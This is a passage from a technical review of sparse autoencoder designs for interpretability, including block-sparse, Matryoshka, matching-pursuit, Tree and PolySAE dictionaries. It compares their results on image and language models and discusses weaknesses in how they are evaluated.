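The experiments on real activations used DINOv3, a recent image model. Reconstruction error keeps falling as blocks grow, so it can't be used to choose the best block size. The experiments instead measured the number of bits needed to describe an activation at a fixed accuracy. This total includes the bits for which blocks are active, their codes, the remaining error, and each activation's share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

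Grouping directions into blocks saves bits mainly by shortening the list of active units. Specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes about 164 bits. If each block has four directions, listing the same 64 directions individually takes about 664 bits. But larger blocks have more coordinates to record.

When the reconstruction explained 80% of the variance, which was enough for image classification and segmentation, the Grassmannian version needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four dimensions. The vanilla version needed the fewest with blocks of one to three dimensions, and a one-dimensional block is just an ordinary latent. The number of bits changed little near these minimums, so Fel and colleagues trust the general advantage of blocks but not any exact block size.

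The clearest example comes from InceptionV1, an older image model with well-known neurons that detect curves. Each of these neurons responds to a narrow range of orientations, and so do the latents of an ordinary SAE. A single block was active at every orientation. Its output contained components that repeat every 360 degrees (59% of the variance), 180 degrees (18%) and 120 degrees (12%).

Any repeating signal can be divided into components like these, so the researchers tested whether noise could produce them. When they gave the same block a pure circle plus noise of matching strength, the second and third components each fell to 0.04% of the variance. The extra components therefore come from the model, and someone looking at separate narrow latents would have little reason to suspect they exist.

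They also rendered twelve objects under a moving artificial sun and searched DINOv3's blocks for ones that tracked the lighting. One block tracked the brightness of the scene and another tracked the amount of shadow, both for all twelve objects. In the image generator SDXL, setting a block to different points on its learned shape produced different versions of a pretzel, a hat or a cup of coffee. These published examples show that the points affect the output, but they don't measure how often this works.

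### Making the early latents work alone

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed the Matryoshka SAE to reduce feature absorption. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the nested dictionaries:

Σₘ ‖x − b − Σᵢ≤ₘ zᵢ dᵢ‖²

The outer sum runs over the chosen sizes m. The first few latents contribute to every reconstruction, which should push them towards general features, while later ones can specialise.

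In the earlier absorption example, a specific feature s occurred only with a general feature g. Suppose the nested dictionaries have one and two latents. If the first latent is inactive when s is present, the one-latent reconstruction misses both features and has a squared error of 2. If the first latent fires for g, the error is 1. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent on that token, but it adds 1 to the error, so training no longer favors it unless the sparsity pressure is very strong.

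On artificial data arranged in a tree, an ordinary SAE's general latent did not fire whenever a specific one did, while the Matryoshka SAE's general latent stayed active. Bussmann and colleagues also report less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

The nested loss doesn't guarantee that the first latent will represent only the general feature. *HiPACE* (2026) points out that an argument that it will needs an extra assumption, because the average activation also contains the specific features. This is the hedging problem described earlier, which arises here because each small dictionary in the series is too narrow for its data.

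Hedging should also distort the specific latents. Suppose a general feature g has three mutually exclusive specific features, s₁, s₂ and s₃, each present on 20% of the tokens where g is present, and all four directions are perpendicular. The average activation on those tokens is g + 0.2(s₁ + s₂ + s₃). If the general latent points in this average direction, the latent for s₁ must add 0.8s₁ − 0.2s₂ − 0.2s₃, and any two specific latents have a cosine of −0.39. The full reconstruction limits how far the general latent tilts, because a tilted general latent is wrong when g occurs alone.

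Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, found negative cosines of this kind. Their artificial data had the same frequencies, with eleven general features, three of which had three specific features each. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided absorption but made the specific latents point away from one another. Two of the four runs they show for perpendicular features failed. A researcher who measured angles in such a dictionary could mistake these negative cosines for opposition between concepts in the model.

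Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs have slightly worse reconstruction and take modestly longer to train. In *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026), which used dictionaries with 16,384 latents, the Matryoshka version's squared error was 13% higher than BatchTopK's on GPT-2 small and 7% higher on Gemma 2 2B. It was also no better at classifying text from a single latent on any of the four models tested, although Bussmann and colleagues found an advantage in probing. Dictionary width may explain part of the difference, since Bussmann and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs degrade less as dictionaries grow.

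### Explaining one feature at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues change the encoder instead. Their design uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents in sequence:

1. Take the dot product of the unexplained part of the activation with every decoder direction.
2. Choose the latent with the largest dot product and use that number as its strength.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution and repeat with what remains.

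This adds the subtraction that Dorrell found missing from ordinary encoders. Matching pursuit only approximates the best code, because it never revises an earlier choice. Suppose two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and true strengths 2 and 1, so the activation is (2.6, 0.8). The first step gives latent 1 a strength of 2.6, which leaves (0, 0.8), and the second gives latent 2 a strength of 0.64. If the directions were perpendicular, two steps would recover 2 and 1 exactly.

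The method therefore suits hierarchies in which general and specific features are perpendicular to each other but features at the same level can overlap. Costa, Fel and colleagues call this conditional orthogonality and take it from Park and colleagues. Overlap within a level does little harm if those features rarely occur together.

In their artificial tree, they varied the cosine between features at the same level:

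| Cosine within a level | Result with matching pursuit |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.3 | Recovered every feature |
| 0.6 | Kept the hierarchy and part of the overlap |
| 0.9 | Kept the hierarchy but lost the overlap |

Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption in these tests. But the comparison wasn't entirely equal, because matching pursuit could keep adding latents until the unexplained part was small, while the other SAEs had to average 1.36 active latents.

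The data also favored separate latents because the strengths of g and s varied independently. An absorbed latent for g + s reconstructs both in one step when their strengths are equal, but leaves an error when they differ. Separate latents for g and s reconstruct both exactly in either case. If a specific feature always had the same strength as its general one, separate latents would have less of an advantage under matching pursuit.

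On four image models, matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than the other SAEs at the same number of active latents. Its dictionary directions overlapped more overall, but less among latents that fired together. A small test on a four-layer language model gave the same results, but Costa, Fel and colleagues call the test preliminary, and there is little other evidence from language models.

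The main drawback is the repeated encoding. With 100 steps, a simple implementation compares the unexplained part with the whole dictionary 100 times, while an ordinary SAE makes only one comparison. A latent's strength also depends on which latents came before it, so a single encoder direction no longer describes what the latent detects, and virtual weights would not capture this dependence.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, 2026) builds parent and child latents into one dictionary. The usual test for such a pair is whether the child fires only when the parent does. Cao shows that this test often links unrelated concepts. For example, if a latent fires on nearly every token, almost any rare latent could pass as its child. Tree SAEs therefore add a second condition that ties parent and child together in the reconstruction. Cao reports that they learn hierarchical pairs much better than existing SAEs and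 remain competitive on several standard benchmarks.

Such a tree has to work against the L1 loss, because Dorrell's condition rules out strictly nested latents.

### Products of latents

All the designs so far add up the contributions of active units. Koromilas and colleagues argue that some meanings are not sums. "Starbucks" has something to do with "star" and with "coffee", but is more specific than the two together. An ordinary dictionary must either give the company its own latent or represent it with latents that don't identify it. PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder and adds products of strengths to the decoder:

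x ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ qᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢ zⱼ zₖ tᵢⱼₖ

The vector qᵢⱼ is what latents i and j add when both are active, beyond their separate contributions, and tᵢⱼₖ is the equivalent for three latents. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

A dictionary with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, too many to store a vector for each. PolySAE instead computes a small number of weighted sums of the latents' strengths (64 are usually enough), squares or cubes them, and maps the results back to activation space. Squaring the sum u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ produces the term 2u₁u₂z₁z₂, so every pair gets an interaction without its own stored vector. The method adds about 3% to the size of a GPT-2 dictionary.

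The average F1 for classifying text from a single latent rose by about 8 points across four models and three kinds of SAE. On GPT-2 small with TopK, it rose from 67.1 to 77.9. The gains were smaller and less consistent on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, where the TopK average rose from 67.7 to 68.4 and scores fell on two of the six tasks. Reconstruction error was usually similar.

Koromilas and colleagues also compared the strength of each pair's interaction with how often the two latents fired together. The correlation was 0.06, versus 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents. They conclude that the interactions capture composition rather than co-occurrence. The low correlation is weak evidence for this, because random interactions would also correlate weakly with co-occurrence. The 64 shared sums give an interaction even to pairs that never fire together, as virtual weights do.

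More direct evidence comes from using GPT-4o-mini to score whether interactions matched the combined meaning of their latents. Of 70,000 pairs with noticeable interactions, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9 out of 1. The strength of this evidence depends on how often pairs with weak interactions would also score above 0.9.

They then tried to steer GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts, such as "Keystone" from latents for Canada and oil. PolySAE's directions raised the target word's rank in 230 of 324 cases and beat an ordinary SAE's on 21 of the 27 concepts. But they steered by adding the two latents' ordinary decoder directions, so the test doesn't show that the product terms cause the effect.

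The decoder's output also depends only on the latents' strengths, so PolySAE can tell a compound concept from two features that happen to fire together only if the encoder gives the two cases different codes. If "star" and "coffee" fire as strongly on a word in a sentence about a film star drinking coffee as they do on "Starbucks", PolySAE adds the same "Starbucks" vector.

A dictionary can also form products before it computes the latents. Koromilas and colleagues describe the bilinear autoencoder of Dooms and Gauderis (2025) as modelling pairs of entries in the activation, whereas PolySAE models pairs of latents. A latent computed from such products could equal x₁² + x₂², which is constant on any circle centred on the origin. Its value could detect the circle, much as a block's norm does, but would not give the position on it.

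### The order of the tokens

An ordinary SAE's loss is a sum over tokens, so shuffling the activations would leave it unchanged. Temporal SAEs, such as those of Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, make use of the order. A simple way to do this would be to penalise changes from one token to the next:

μ Σᵢ (zᵢ,ₜ − zᵢ,ₜ₋₁)²

A "French" latent that stays at strength 1 for 20 tokens would add 2μ to the loss, once μ for switching on and once for switching off. Twenty latents that each fire at strength 1 on a single word would add 40μ. Such a penalty is based on the assumption that important features change slowly, which is reasonable for topic or language but wrong for first letters or punctuation.

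Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks applied directly to language or video would fit poorly, and they cite work on temporal dictionaries in support. Their tests all used image models or artificial data, so the strongest results for block sparsity don't come from language models, where most researchers use SAEs.

### Whether the structure is really there

A dictionary that must use blocks will return blocks whatever the model contains, but Fel and colleagues argue that a block can leave its extra dimensions unused. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block in DINOv3, the average block effectively used about three. Most of their artificial shapes had fewer than four dimensions, but the vanilla version's four-dimensional blocks still recovered them well.

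This shows that the method doesn't use every dimension available to it, but not that the three dimensions belong to one concept. Two unrelated features that often occur together activate one block if they share it and two if they don't, so block sparsity also favors merging them. The separability and mixture indices that Engels and colleagues used for circles could help find such blocks. Training the same dictionary on an untrained network would be another useful control.

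Matching pursuit provides direct evidence that an assumption can override the data. When features at the same level had a cosine of 0.9, the dictionary kept the hierarchy but lost the similarity between them. Costa, Fel and colleagues accept that their assumption may not suit flat or categorical concepts. They present the method as a way to study one kind of structure, not as a better SAE in general.

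Researchers also have to choose the shape of the structure. Every block in one of Fel and colleagues' dictionaries has the same number of dimensions, although a line needs one and a sphere needs three. Counting bits narrows the choice, but the result differed between their three versions. In the artificial test, they reported each method's results at its best settings, which a researcher who didn't know the true shapes couldn't identify in the same way. Matryoshka SAEs need a list of sizes, and Bussmann and colleagues partly avoid this choice by drawing new sizes at random for each training batch.

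### Reading and scoring a group

An ordinary latent can have a short label because it has one direction and one strength. A block's coordinates, however, have no fixed meaning, because rotating its axes and its code together leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Labels for individual coordinates would therefore depend on which axes training happened to produce.

Fel and colleagues use a block's norm to measure how strongly its concept is present, as a latent's strength does. To show where an activation lies within the concept, they find the directions in which the block's output varies most and display the activation's position along them as a colour. This works well for images, where a reader can see a block change from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, but such a change would be harder to show with a list of text passages. In SDXL, the axes of their maps had no clear meaning even when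 neighbouring points gave similar images.

Benchmarks designed for single latents may not compare them fairly with blocks. Fel and colleagues looked for the one block that best detected each class of image, and blocks beat ordinary latents at every sparsity level. However, to get a single score from a block, they used the class labels to fit the best direction inside it. Part of the advantage may come from this fitting, because a single latent has only one direction and can't be adjusted in the same way.

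A single-latent benchmark can also make a design look better by ignoring what ordinary latents do together. Koromilas and colleagues report how much F1 improves when the classifier can use five latents instead of one. Adding those gains to their single-latent scores for TopK dictionaries gives:

| Model | Ordinary, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | Ordinary, five latents | PolySAE, five latents |
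|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

Koromilas and colleagues take the smaller gains as a sign that PolySAE concentrates meaning in fewer latents. This fits the results on the first three models, where PolySAE stays ahead. On Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary dictionary overtakes PolySAE by 7 points with one kind of SAE, but PolySAE stays ahead with the other two. Much of the information that seems to come from the new decoder in the single-latent test was already in the ordinary dictionary, spread over several latents.
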